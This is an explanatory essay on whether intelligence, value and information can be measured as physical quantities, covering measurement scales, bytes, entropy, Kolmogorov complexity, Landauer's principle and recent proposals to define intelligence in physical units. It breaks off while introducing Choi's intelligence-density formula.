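# Can intelligence or value be measured as a physical quantity? Bytes, utility, and the engineering metrics used instead

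## What makes something a physical quantity

A hard disk holds a definite number of bytes, and if two people disagree about the number, at least one of them is wrong. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disputed whether an agent (a person, an animal or a program that chooses what to do) has a definite amount of intelligence in the same way, and whether an outcome, such as a patient's recovery, has a definite amount of value. Engineers who build decision-making systems have mostly worked without settling the dispute. They compare systems by the number of bits it takes to write them down, by how often two of them act differently, and by how much worse one does than another at a stated goal. Judging these substitutes, or the larger claims about intelligence and value, requires some idea of what it takes for a property to have a size.

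### The definition in metrology

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) is the common dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains it. The entry in the third edition, JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.1 quantity*, defines a quantity as a "property of a phenomenon, body, or substance, where the property has a magnitude", and adds that this magnitude must be expressible as a number together with a reference. For a table 3 metres long, the number is 3 and the reference is the metre.

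JCGM also accepts a measurement procedure or a reference material in place of a unit as the reference, and the entry's examples include Rockwell hardness alongside energy and electric charge. To find the Rockwell hardness of a steel sample, a technician presses a standard point into it under prescribed loads and converts the depth of the dent into a number. That number refers only to that procedure. The vocabulary also admits quantities whose values can only be put in order. These have no units, and their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Charles Ehrlich's *Overview and Rationale of VIM3* gives the example of a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five.

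A fourth edition, now in preparation, defines "quantity" differently. The draft on which national bodies could vote from April to July 2026, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), defines quantities by the comparisons that make sense between them, for instance by ratio or difference. It drops the word "magnitude", which is hard to translate and which some people treat as a synonym of "quantity". An earlier draft, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), records disagreement over whether order alone is enough. The definition still includes ordinal properties, largely to avoid changing too much at once. It no longer mentions a reference because one length can be twice another before anybody has picked a unit, according to the working group's replies to comments, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

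In the narrower sense that is useful for intelligence and value, a physical quantity is a property whose size can be stated as a number times a unit, such as 3 metres. A disk's capacity is supposed to qualify, but pain ratings do not, whatever they are called. For "3 metres" to mean anything, being three times as long as the metre has to be a fact about the object that somebody could establish without already having the numbers.

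### Why rods have lengths

We can compare and combine the lengths of rods without using numbers. Laying two rods side by side with one pair of ends flush shows which is longer, which gives an order. Laying two rods end to end and treating the result as a new rod gives an operation that measurement theorists call concatenation.

The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1887 that an order and an operation of the right kind are enough to assign numbers to a property, and the mathematician Otto Hölder published a more rigorous version in 1901. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, a review for psychologists, list conditions close to Hölder's. Any two rods must be comparable, and if *x* is at least as long as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* must be at least as long as *z*. Replacing one piece of a joined rod with a longer piece must make the whole longer. A joined rod must be longer than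 each of its parts. The length of three joined rods must not depend on which two were joined first. If one rod is longer than another, some third rod must be short enough to fit into the gap. Finally, enough copies of any rod, joined together, must exceed the length of any other rod.

If rods behave like this, one can give each rod *x* a positive number φ(*x*) such that

φ(*x*) ≥ φ(*y*) exactly when *x* is at least as long as *y*, and

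φ(*x* joined to *y*) = φ(*x*) + φ(*y*).

The theorem is based on the familiar procedure for measuring length. We choose a rod as the unit, lay copies of it end to end beside the target, and count them. If the target is between seven and eight copies long, we repeat with a rod one tenth as long, and so on to any precision. Somebody else may start with a different rod and get different numbers. The second half of the theorem is that the two sets of numbers can differ only by a constant factor, as lengths in metres and feet do.

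Using addition to represent joining rods is a convenience. Replacing φ with 2 to the power φ would keep the rods in the same order but turn joining into multiplication. For example, rods of 3 and 4 metres would have the numbers 8 and 16, and the joined rod would have 128. This scale is also consistent with how rods behave, but physicists settled on addition, which left only the unit to choose.

The conditions are also idealised. Pan balances collapse under heavy loads, and rods join properly only on a flat surface, whose size limits their combined length. Equality within the precision of an instrument is not transitive, since *a* may match *b*, and *b* may match *c*, while *a* visibly exceeds *c*. But real rods come close to meeting the conditions, as people learned by handling them.

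### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Many properties support less than this. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. By its final report in 1940, its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. One of the scales they argued over was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped construct. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be rescaled without losing any information the scale conveys.

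The Mohs scale ranks mineral hardness from talc at 1 to diamond at 10 using a scratch test, in which the harder mineral scratches the softer. The scale is ordinal, so any renumbering that preserves the order is just as good, such as the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. In the original numbers, diamond (10) exceeds corundum (9) by as much as gypsum (2) exceeds talc (1). In the squared numbers the two gaps are 19 and 3, so the claim that they are equal is meaningless. Comparisons of averages also depend on the numbering. A piece of talc and a piece of topaz (8) average 4.5, less than two pieces of apatite at 5 each, but with the squares the averages are 32.5 and 25, which reverses the comparison. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal measurements. He granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, but advised caution about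 the conclusions.

Celsius temperature is on an interval scale, so one may multiply the numbers by a positive constant and then add another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32). This conversion changes the ratio between two temperatures. It makes no sense to say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and zero on the Celsius scale is not an absence of temperature. The conversion does preserve ratios of differences. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

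Mass is on a ratio scale, where only the unit can change. If one stone is twice as heavy as another in kilograms, it is also twice as heavy in pounds. But whether a stone's mass is a bigger number than its length depends on the units. For a stone of 2 kilograms and 3 metres, the mass is the smaller number, but it becomes the larger one if the mass is written as 2,000 grams. An absolute scale is stricter and doesn't allow even the unit to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* places counts and probabilities on this scale.

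In all of these examples, a statement has meaning on a scale only if every allowed rescaling leaves its truth unchanged. This is a good working rule, though Narens and Luce caution that nobody has fully worked out when it is the right criterion or what should replace it when it isn't.

The scale used for a property can change. Temperature moved from Celsius to kelvins, whose zero is not arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention that the hardness tests of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop place hardness on ratio scales. So an ordinal procedure is weak evidence that the property it measures is merely ordinal. However, the Vickers test divides a load by the area of the dent it leaves, and resisting a dent is not obviously the same as resisting a scratch. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations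 used to measure it, would have counted two properties here. Few philosophers have followed him that far, but the same worry applies whenever someone improves a scale by changing the procedure.

The spacing of a scale can be a matter of convention, just as its zero can. Ernst Mach observed in 1896 that the fluids in thermometers expand at different rates, and that these rates are not linearly related, so equal steps on one fluid's column are unequal on another's. He concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until someone chooses a standard. Realists about measurement disagree. They point out that scientists speak of error and work to reduce it, and that different methods often converge on the same value. They argue that both are hard to explain if there is no true value to find. Convergence is the better test of whether a property is more than a product of its measuring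 procedure, because people can also try to reduce error relative to a pure convention.

### Measuring without laying things end to end

Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British Association's committee, held that measurement from first principles needs a physical way of adding. He also allowed for derived quantities, which are calculated from other quantities. Density is the standard example. Joining two identical blocks of iron doubles the mass and the volume but leaves the density unchanged, so joining does not add densities. Density is still on a ratio scale, because it is the quotient of two quantities that are on ratio scales. Iron is about 2.9 times as dense as aluminium in any units.

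Stevens thought that physical addition got more prominence than it deserved. He claimed that, with three suitably built balances, one could make a set of standard weights without putting two of them in the same pan. A more thorough answer came in 1964, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published their theory of conjoint measurement. *Fundamental Measurement*, a short note on the episode, sets Campbell's demand for a physical process of addition beside the abstract of their paper, which describes measurement based on comparing pairs, each made up of two different kinds of thing.

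Suppose a person ranks offers of money that differ in amount and in delay. Nobody can lay the attraction of one offer end to end with the attraction of another. But if her ranking comes from adding a contribution *f* from the amount to a contribution *g* from the delay, it has to obey certain conditions, and one can check them from the ranking alone. The simplest is that a larger amount which wins at one delay must win at every delay. A more demanding condition, double cancellation, involves three amounts and three delays. Say that she prefers £30 in a month to £20 today, and £20 in a year to £10 in a month. Then

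*f*(30) + *g*(month) > *f*(20) + *g*(today), and

*f*(20) + *g*(year) > *f*(10) + *g*(month).

Adding the two lines puts *f*(20) and *g*(month) on both sides, where they cancel, leaving *f*(30) + *g*(year) > *f*(10) + *g*(today). She must therefore prefer £30 in a year to £10 today. If she takes the £10, no numbers for the amounts and delays will reproduce her choices as sums.

If she passes, and if further conditions like those for rods hold, the ranking also yields equal steps. Some larger amount, received after a month's wait, is exactly as good to her as £10 today. A third amount, received after a month's wait, is exactly as good to her as that second amount today. Each step up in money offsets the same month's wait, so the two steps contribute equally. Repeating the procedure gives a scale for the contribution of money, which Luce and Tukey proved is an interval scale. The method works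 in physics too. The order of a gas's volumes under different temperatures and pressures is enough to construct additive scales for temperature and pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorists in this tradition held that all the traditional physical attributes, and many psychological ones, can be treated this way.

The person who takes the £10 illustrates a point the psychologist Joel Michell has insisted on for decades. He holds that numbers are ratios between quantities and that to measure is to estimate such a ratio. An attribute without the right internal structure has no ratios to estimate. Whether it has that structure is an empirical hypothesis that a test can refute, and devising a rule for assigning numbers doesn't confirm it. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* notes that critics, including Michell, doubt that ordinary mental testing has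 ever confirmed that mental attributes have this structure.

Stevens took the opposite view. He called any assignment of numerals by consistent rules measurement of some sort, and then asked which sort. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the sort of measurement is a matter of fact, and it takes more than intuition to show that a procedure yields a ratio scale. Narens and Luce accepted much of Stevens's scheme but objected that he had no adequate grounds for claiming ratio scales for his own later method, in which people assigned numbers directly to how loud a tone seemed.

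Michell (2020) also argues against treating measurement as a mapping from objects to numbers, and Rizza (2025) argues that philosophers don't yet adequately understand what the mathematical models of measurement do. Neither dispute has to be settled to accept the empirical point that people could only discover by testing rods that they satisfy Hölder's conditions. In practice, the tests are less decisive than the algebra suggests. People choose inconsistently from day to day, so a single violation of double cancellation is only weak evidence that an attribute isn't quantitative, and a ranking of a few items can pass by luck.

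Much of what people want to measure in artificial intelligence is not yet ready for such tests. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts length, which has well-established axioms, with attributes such as capability, fairness and alignment, which researchers often have poor grounds for combining or even ranking.

### Policies, utilities and a small example

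The working metrics apply to agents that choose. An agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent may face. A utility function represents somebody's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist, on an interval scale, if the preferences meet certain conditions. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of the outcomes it leads to, weighted by their probabilities.

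The metrics can be compared on a decision problem small enough to work out by hand. An agent faces one of four situations, each with probability one quarter. These probabilities are the reference distribution, the weights that somebody has to fix before computing any average. In each situation the agent has two actions, one right and one wrong. The wrong action is always worth 0 points. The right action is worth 1 point in each of the first three situations, which could be routine requests, and 100 points in the fourth, which could be an emergency. The points are utilities, and the example stipulates their values.

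Policy P gets the three routine requests right and the emergency wrong, while policy Q does the reverse. The best policy takes the right action in every case.

| Situation | Probability | Best policy | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected utility | | 25.75 | 0.75 | 25 |

Each entry in the bottom row is its column's total points divided by four: 103/4 for the best policy, 3/4 for P and 100/4 for Q.

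## How far information in bytes is an objective measure

"Information in bytes" can mean the capacity of a device such as a disk, the average length of a source's messages when encoded as compactly as possible, or the length of the shortest program that prints a given file. These numbers can differ enormously for the same file. Each also depends on a choice somebody has to make first: how to read the device, which probability distribution to use, or which reference machine to use.

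### Storage capacity

A device's storage capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can reliably hold. A switch with two states holds one bit. Eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 joint states and hold eight bits, or one byte. Combining two devices multiplies their numbers of states, so their capacities add, just as lengths do, and two one-terabyte disks hold two terabytes. Using base 10 instead would divide every capacity by the same factor, about 3.32, which is the number of bits in a decimal digit. Capacity is therefore measured on a ratio scale, and the base of the logarithm sets the unit.

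Storage devices break one of the conditions that rods satisfy. A three-state device holds more than a two-state device, but no device is small enough to fit into the gap between them. Anything that stores information has at least two states, so joining it to the two-state device would give at least four. This matters little, because people can count the states directly and can compare several copies at once. Five three-state devices have 243 joint states, just short of a byte's 256, so each holds slightly less than 8/5 of a bit.

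The number of bytes a device can hold depends on which of its physical states count as distinct. A flash memory cell stores an electric charge, and the controller, the chip that runs the memory, determines the charge level from a voltage. The cell holds one bit if the controller distinguishes two levels and four bits if it distinguishes sixteen, since 2⁴ = 16. Eight billion such cells can therefore hold either one gigabyte or four. Some drives use the same cells both ways, first writing data quickly at one bit per cell and later packing it more densely. With sixteen levels, the gaps are narrower and misreadings more common, so the manufacturer has to decide what error rate is tolerable.

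"Reliably" also implies a length of time. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) describes a one-bit memory made from a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring positions. Random jolts from the surrounding water moved the bead to the other position about once every 3,000 seconds, so the memory was reliable enough for a measurement that takes half a minute but not for storing a bit until the next day. Two engineers who agree on the reading procedure, the error rate and the storage time will agree on the capacity.

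### Shannon entropy

The measure that Claude Shannon published in 1948 belongs to a source of messages. If the source produces message *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy in bits per message is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

For a fair coin, each side contributes ½ × 1, so *H* is 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten,

*H* = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits.

Suppose a clerk records the tosses of the uneven coin in pairs, writing 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. The pairs have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so the average codeword is 1.29 bits long, or 0.645 bits per toss. Longer blocks bring the average closer to 0.469 bits per toss, and Shannon proved that no code can do better if a reader must be able to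 recover every sequence. At that limit, a million tosses take about 58,600 bytes, compared with 125,000 at one bit per toss.

An entropy figure is only as objective as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a coin favours heads by nine to one, someone who believed it favoured tails by the same odds, and designed the ideal code for that belief, would use about 3 bits per toss. Further tosses would reveal the mistake, but there is no such check for a single file. A novel could come from a source that prints only that novel, whose entropy is zero, or from one that strings letters together at random, whose entropy is very large, and the text alone doesn't determine which source to assume.

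### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure the information in a single string without assuming probabilities for its source. Many different programs print a given string *x* and then stop. The number of bits in the shortest of them is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*(*x*). This definition requires choosing a reference machine, in effect a programming language, because the same task takes more characters in some languages than in others.

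The invariance theorem limits how much this choice can matter. Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines, meaning machines that can run any program at all once it has been suitably translated. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *V*'s language that runs on *U*. Putting it in front of the shortest *V* program for *x* gives a *U* program for *x* that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

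Since *c* does not depend on *x*, it matters less and less as strings grow. But for any particular string, the choice of machine can change the complexity almost arbitrarily. For example, a machine could print the text of *Hamlet* whenever a program begins with 0, and otherwise drop the first bit and run the rest as the original machine would. On this machine *Hamlet* has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. The theorem still holds, with a constant about as large as the complexity of *Hamlet* on the original machine. The same method can make either of two long strings the simpler one, so even their order depends on the machine. A change of machine can add a different amount to each string's complexity, whereas a change from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor.

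Nobody would seriously use the *Hamlet* machine, and ordinary languages mostly give the same answer where the differences are large. But deciding which languages count as ordinary takes a judgement that does not follow from the theorem. The share of strings that can be compressed, however, is limited on every machine. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are fewer short programs than long strings.

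No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above some threshold, such as a billion bits. The search program would need only the complexity calculator, a loop and the threshold number, so for a large enough threshold it would be far shorter than the threshold. It would therefore print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. People can still find upper bounds. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it can together reproduce the original, so the complexity is at most their combined length, though a shorter program may exist.

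### A file of a million zeros

Consider a text file that consists of the character 0 a million times over.

| Measure | What has to be fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One byte per character | 1,000,000 bytes |
| Shannon entropy | The source prints only zeros | 0 bytes |
| Shannon entropy | The source picks each digit at random from ten | about 415,000 bytes |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The Python programming language | at most 18 bytes |

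The size in the top row would be the same for any million characters in this encoding, and would double in an encoding that uses two bytes per character, as some common ones do. The entropies are properties of the two imagined sources. Either source could have produced the file, although the random one almost certainly would not have. The 18 bytes in the last row are the Python command print("0"*1000000), whose output matches the file except for an added line break at the end. They exclude the Python interpreter, which takes up megabytes, because it counts as part of the reference machine.

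The decimal digits of π show another difference between entropy and complexity. In the first million digits, 0 through 9 each appear about equally often, so a code based only on those frequencies needs roughly 415,000 bytes, while a program of a few hundred characters can print all million digits.

### Whether information is physical

In 1991 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published an article titled "Information Is Physical". Nobody disputes the weakest form of this claim, that every stored bit needs a carrier, such as a charge or a mark on paper. Landauer's principle, which he proposed in 1961, is the stronger claim that erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat on average, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a terabyte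 at this minimum would release about 23 billionths of a joule. According to Bérut and colleagues, silicon circuits in 2012 used about a thousand times the per-bit minimum for each logical operation.

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, uses a single molecule in a box to explain why erasing a bit releases heat. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stands for 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Erasing the memory means bringing the molecule to the left, wherever it started. Someone who knows which side it is on can either leave it on the left or slide it over from the right in a compartment of constant size, which ideally takes no work. A procedure that has to work in both cases can do neither. The usual procedure is to remove the partition, let the molecule move through the whole box, and slowly push it back into the left half,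 which releases *kT* ln 2 of heat.

The operator can also make erasure release less heat for one starting side than for the other, by first sliding the partition until the left compartment takes up a fraction *p* of the box. Erasure then releases −*kT* ln *p* of heat if the molecule started on the left and −*kT* ln(1 − *p*) if it started on the right. With *p* = 0.9, these amounts are 0.105 *kT* and 2.303 *kT*. If the memory holds a toss of the uneven coin, with heads on the left, the average is 0.325 *kT*, which is the coin's entropy of 0.469 bits multiplied by *kT* ln 2. Myrvold proves that no other procedure releases less heat for both starting positions.

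The minimum heat released by erasing data therefore depends on what is known about the data. Resetting the eight million bits of the file of zeros with a procedure suited to random data would release at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Someone who knew the file's contents could, in principle, use a procedure designed for them and release no heat.

### Testing Landauer's principle

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, drifting in a thin layer of water. Every 10 milliseconds a computer estimated the particle's position from a camera image and applied voltages that pushed the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. The valleys were 5 micrometres apart, and the ridge between them was 13 *kT* high, so the particle almost never crossed by chance.

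To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge again and removed the tilt. The particle ended up on the right wherever it had started. In a control experiment they left out the tilt, so the particle was equally likely to end up on either side and the memory still had two possible states. They calculated the energy used in each cycle from the particle's path and the landscape they had imposed.

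The work varied a lot between cycles, and some erasures took less than *kT* ln 2. Slower cycles took less work on average, as theory predicts, so the experimenters extrapolated to infinitely slow ones. The extrapolated work was 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* for erasure, against a predicted 0.69 *kT*, and 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT* for the control, slightly above the predicted zero. This is good evidence that the loss of one of the two possible states accounts for the work, because the manipulations were otherwise so alike. The average heat also approached the limit as cycles got slower in the earlier test by Bérut and colleagues, where the bead reached the intended side in at most about 95 per cent of cycles.

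These figures leave out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the lighting. The 5-milliwatt laser that illuminated Jun and colleagues' particle gave off over 10¹⁸ times as much energy in one second as they were trying to measure. Leaving out the equipment's energy use is reasonable if the question is what happens to the particle, but critics of the principle ask whether that is the right question.

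The limit of *kT* ln 2 also assumes that the two states of the memory are alike. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with a memory in which one state gave the particle more room than the other. The average work of erasure could then fall below *kT* ln 2.

### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, considers the neglect of thermal fluctuations the most serious fault in this literature. Any process on the scale of molecules can run backwards by chance. Making completion *r* times as likely as reversal requires creating at least *k* ln *r* of entropy, which by the second law of thermodynamics cannot decrease overall. For odds of 20 to 1, that is about 3*k*, more than four times the *k* ln 2 that Landauer's principle attaches to a bit. This requirement applies to every step, whatever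 the step does to the data. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, calculates that the energy of a single molecule typically fluctuates by about 1.2 *kT*, while the heat that Landauer's principle attaches to a bit is only 0.69 *kT*.

In *Some Like It Hot* (2019), the physicists Jordan and Manikandan replied that Landauer's figure is a lower bound, which real devices exceed, and that a sufficiently slow process can approach it. Norton answered that the electric fields and circuits that drive such a process fluctuate too. In *Shakin' All Over* (2020), Myrvold derived the bound from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that perfectly reversible processes exist.

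Myrvold and Norton (2023) explain in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’…”* how both results can be correct. Norton counts the entropy created in every part of the apparatus, including whatever moves the partition, while Myrvold counts only the memory and the heat reservoirs in contact with it. An engineer calculating the total entropy a molecular computer creates therefore needs Norton's figure, whereas Myrvold's isolates the part that comes from mapping several states to one. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Norton also denies that this part has anything to do with information.

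His reason is that the probabilities mean different things. A molecule in an undivided box moves from side to side, and its probability of being on the left reflects how much time it spends there. But a molecule that stores a bit has to stay on one side, and "probability one half" describes only somebody's ignorance of which side it is on. Shannon's formula applies to both cases, but in Norton's view it only measures how spread out a distribution is, much as the variance does. A memory holding unknown data has no more thermodynamic entropy than a blank one. The entropy created in the usual erasure procedure comes from removing the partition, and Norton says nobody has shown that every form of erasure needs such a step.

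Landauer had already given the main reason for thinking that erasure requires this step. Avoiding it takes one routine for a stored 0 and another for a stored 1, and Jordan and Manikandan argue that whoever selects the routine must have a record of the bit, so the bit has moved elsewhere. Norton regards this argument as a guess based on how present-day computers work. It seems stronger than he allows as an account of what "erase" means, since most people would not say that resetting a memory destroys information if a copy survives in the control circuit. But it is not a proof about every physical device.

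Norton also says that the literature contains no procedure that takes less work when the odds are uneven, as the link to Shannon's formula would require. Myrvold's sliding partition looks like one, at least if we ignore what moving it requires. It changes the sizes of the compartments to fit the odds, and Norton's own calculation gives Shannon's expression when the sizes fit the odds in this way. For Myrvold, calling ignorance entropy is a matter of terminology. Not knowing how a tossed coin landed is thermodynamically relevant only if somebody could use the knowledge to get more work out of the coin.

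An older objection concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to defeat the second law of thermodynamics. The physicist Charles Bennett argued that the demon fails because it must eventually erase its record of the molecules. Norton and John Earman objected in the late 1990s that his argument either assumes the second law, in which case the appeal to information adds nothing, or needs a new principle that nobody has independently justified. In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2002), the philosopher of physics Jeffrey Bub defended Bennett's view that destroying information must increase entropy, while acquiring it need not. Bennett himself accepted that his argument assumes the second law, but thought it still taught something, since distinguished physicists had wrongly believed that every elementary act of information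 processing must dissipate about *kT* of energy.

Even if Landauer's principle is right, it gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit under certain conditions, not a measure of how much information there is. That minimum halves if the memory is at 150 K rather than 300 K, while the number of bits stays the same.

### The bit and the byte as units

Standards bodies recognize the bit and the byte as units. In February 2025 the International Electrotechnical Commission issued a second edition of IEC 80000-13, the international standard for quantities and units in information science and technology (IEC, 2025). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *IEC 80000-13* (2025), lists the bit, the octet and the byte among its keywords. An octet is always eight bits, but some early computers had bytes of other sizes.

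The new edition also adds to the binary prefixes, which prevent a common confusion between units based on powers of 1,000 and those based on powers of 1,024. A kilobyte is 1,000 bytes and a kibibyte is 1,024, and the gap widens for larger units. A disk sold as one terabyte appears as about 931 gigabytes on a computer that divides by powers of 1,024 but keeps the decimal names, though the number of bytes is the same.

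Neither the bit nor the byte is a unit in the International System of Units (SI), although people routinely attach SI prefixes to both. In November 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which governs the SI, added the prefixes ronna (10²⁷) and quetta (10³⁰), along with ronto (10⁻²⁷) and quecto (10⁻³⁰). It did so partly because data science needs to express quantities of digital information beyond 10²⁴ (CGPM, 2022). This was the first extension of the prefixes since 1991, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2022). Being outside the SI does not make the byte a worse unit, since the hour is not an SI unit either.

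A byte count is objective in a narrow sense. Once people have fixed the encoding, including which physical states count as different, anyone who counts correctly gets the same number. That number doesn't measure what the data mean. Shuffling all the characters in a medical record makes it useless to doctors but leaves its size in bytes unchanged. Schroeder (2024), in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, criticises researchers for studying the quantity of information while neglecting its meaning and structure. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside because a telephone line has to carry every message, whatever it is about. That was a sound decision for telephone lines, but it limits what anyone can infer from the size of a file, whether it holds a novel, a trained model or a statement of somebody's values.

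## Attempts to define intelligence in physical units

Several researchers have tried to give intelligence a unit, as density has, by combining measurable quantities such as energy, information, volume or electrical power. Any such formula yields a quantity, but it is harder to show that this quantity is intelligence and that it can be calculated without first specifying a goal, a range of tasks or a boundary around the agent.

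### Work per nat

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a preprint from the University of Edinburgh, defines an agent's intelligence as

χ = *W* / *I*,

where *W* is the work that the agent causes in its environment and *I* is the information that it irreversibly processes. He measures information in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nat. Work is in joules, which makes the unit of intelligence the joule per nat. Like density, χ is on a ratio scale but does not add up when things are combined. Two identical agents working side by side cause twice the work and process twice the nats, so together they are exactly as intelligent as one of them.

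To calculate the numerator, Fagan draws a surface around the agent and takes the whole region that influences from that surface could reach during a chosen period. He adds up how much usable energy runs down in that region, as when falling water ends up slightly warming a riverbed. Much of this would happen anyway, so he subtracts the total for a passive baseline, which has the same starting conditions but nothing flowing out of the agent. An agent therefore gets full credit for an avalanche it starts with a small push, but none for an avalanche it only watches. Fagan wants this kind of leverage to count, and one of his examples is flipping a single bit that triggers a large automated action.

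The denominator, *I*, counts the distinctions that the agent destroys. Moving a stored number from one part of a memory to another adds nothing to *I*, because the number is not lost. Resetting an unknown bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, adds 0.69 nat. If an agent destroyed no distinctions, *I* would be zero, so Fagan assigns it no finite intelligence. He also generalises Landauer's principle to convert nats into a minimum energy, so χ can be expressed as a pure number, joules of work per joule of minimum computing energy.

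### A relay and a mathematician

An idealised relay at a reservoir erases one bit (about 0.69 nats) and opens a sluice, and a thousand tonnes of water fall 100 metres, releasing about 10⁹ joules. In the passive baseline the sluice stays shut, so all of this energy counts, and the relay's intelligence is 10⁹/0.69, or about 1.4 billion joules per nat.

A mathematician spends a year on a proof and does perhaps 100 joules of work with her pencil. Suppose she irreversibly processes only a million nats, about 180 kilobytes, which is far less than a human brain would process in that time. Her score is then 0.0001 joules per nat, more than ten trillion times lower than the relay's. The gap depends on the period chosen. If engineers use her theorem decades later to design a power station, the station's energy counts towards her work over a century but not over a year, and no physical law determines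 which period to use.

Subtracting the baseline can also penalise an agent for doing something useful. Suppose a corroded sluice is about to give way, and a second relay drops a safety gate first. In the baseline 10⁹ joules dissipate, but in reality almost none do. *W* is therefore about −10⁹ joules, so by this measure the relay has negative intelligence for preventing the flood.

Even the "one bit" in the denominator depends on the level of description. A real relay might turn a millijoule into heat each time it switches, which corresponds to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ nats at room temperature. Counting all of them would lower the first relay's score to about four billionths of a joule per nat. Fagan's general treatment counts only the irreversibility visible at a chosen level of description, but a later formula derives the nats from the agent's physical dissipation, which seems to include this heat.

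He does define where an agent ends. The surroundings must affect the agent only through its boundary, and the description must preserve the internal states that matter for prediction and control while leaving out superfluous variables. The best boundary is then the one that maximises χ together with a second ratio, work per nat of *preserved* information, which he calls consciousness as a label for a physical quantity, not a claim about experience. The boundary is therefore calculated instead of assumed. But this rule seems to favour triggers. Widening the boundary to include the engineer who decides when to open the sluice adds many nats, both destroyed and preserved, without changing the work done. Both ratios fall, so the rule would identify the relay as the agent and the engineer as part of its environment.

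Fagan also defines a goal-aligned variant, which counts only the work relevant to some goal. If the goal is to generate electricity, water that drives a turbine counts and water that floods a field doesn't. This fixes the basic measure's worst flaw, that pure destruction can score as highly as achievement. It doesn't raise the mathematician's score, because the relevant part of 100 joules is at most 100 joules, and joules don't measure the difficulty of finding the proof. It also doesn't lower the score of a relay whose sluice happens to feed a turbine.

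The goal comes from outside the physics. Fagan writes of "externally specified goals" and describes his measures as relative to a scale and a boundary. Two people with identical instruments could therefore disagree about an agent's intelligence until they agreed on its goal. Without a goal, the basic formula measures leverage per unit of information destroyed, which may well be a useful physical quantity but is high even for a tripwire.

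### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also a preprint, leaves energy out. He defines the intelligence density of a physical system as

log₂ *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs that the system can give to different inputs, and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the system. For a neural network, *C* is the total size of its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does. Two outputs are independent if knowing one of them barely shortens the shortest program that prints the other, so the definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Both halves of the fraction are in bits, and the result is a pure number.

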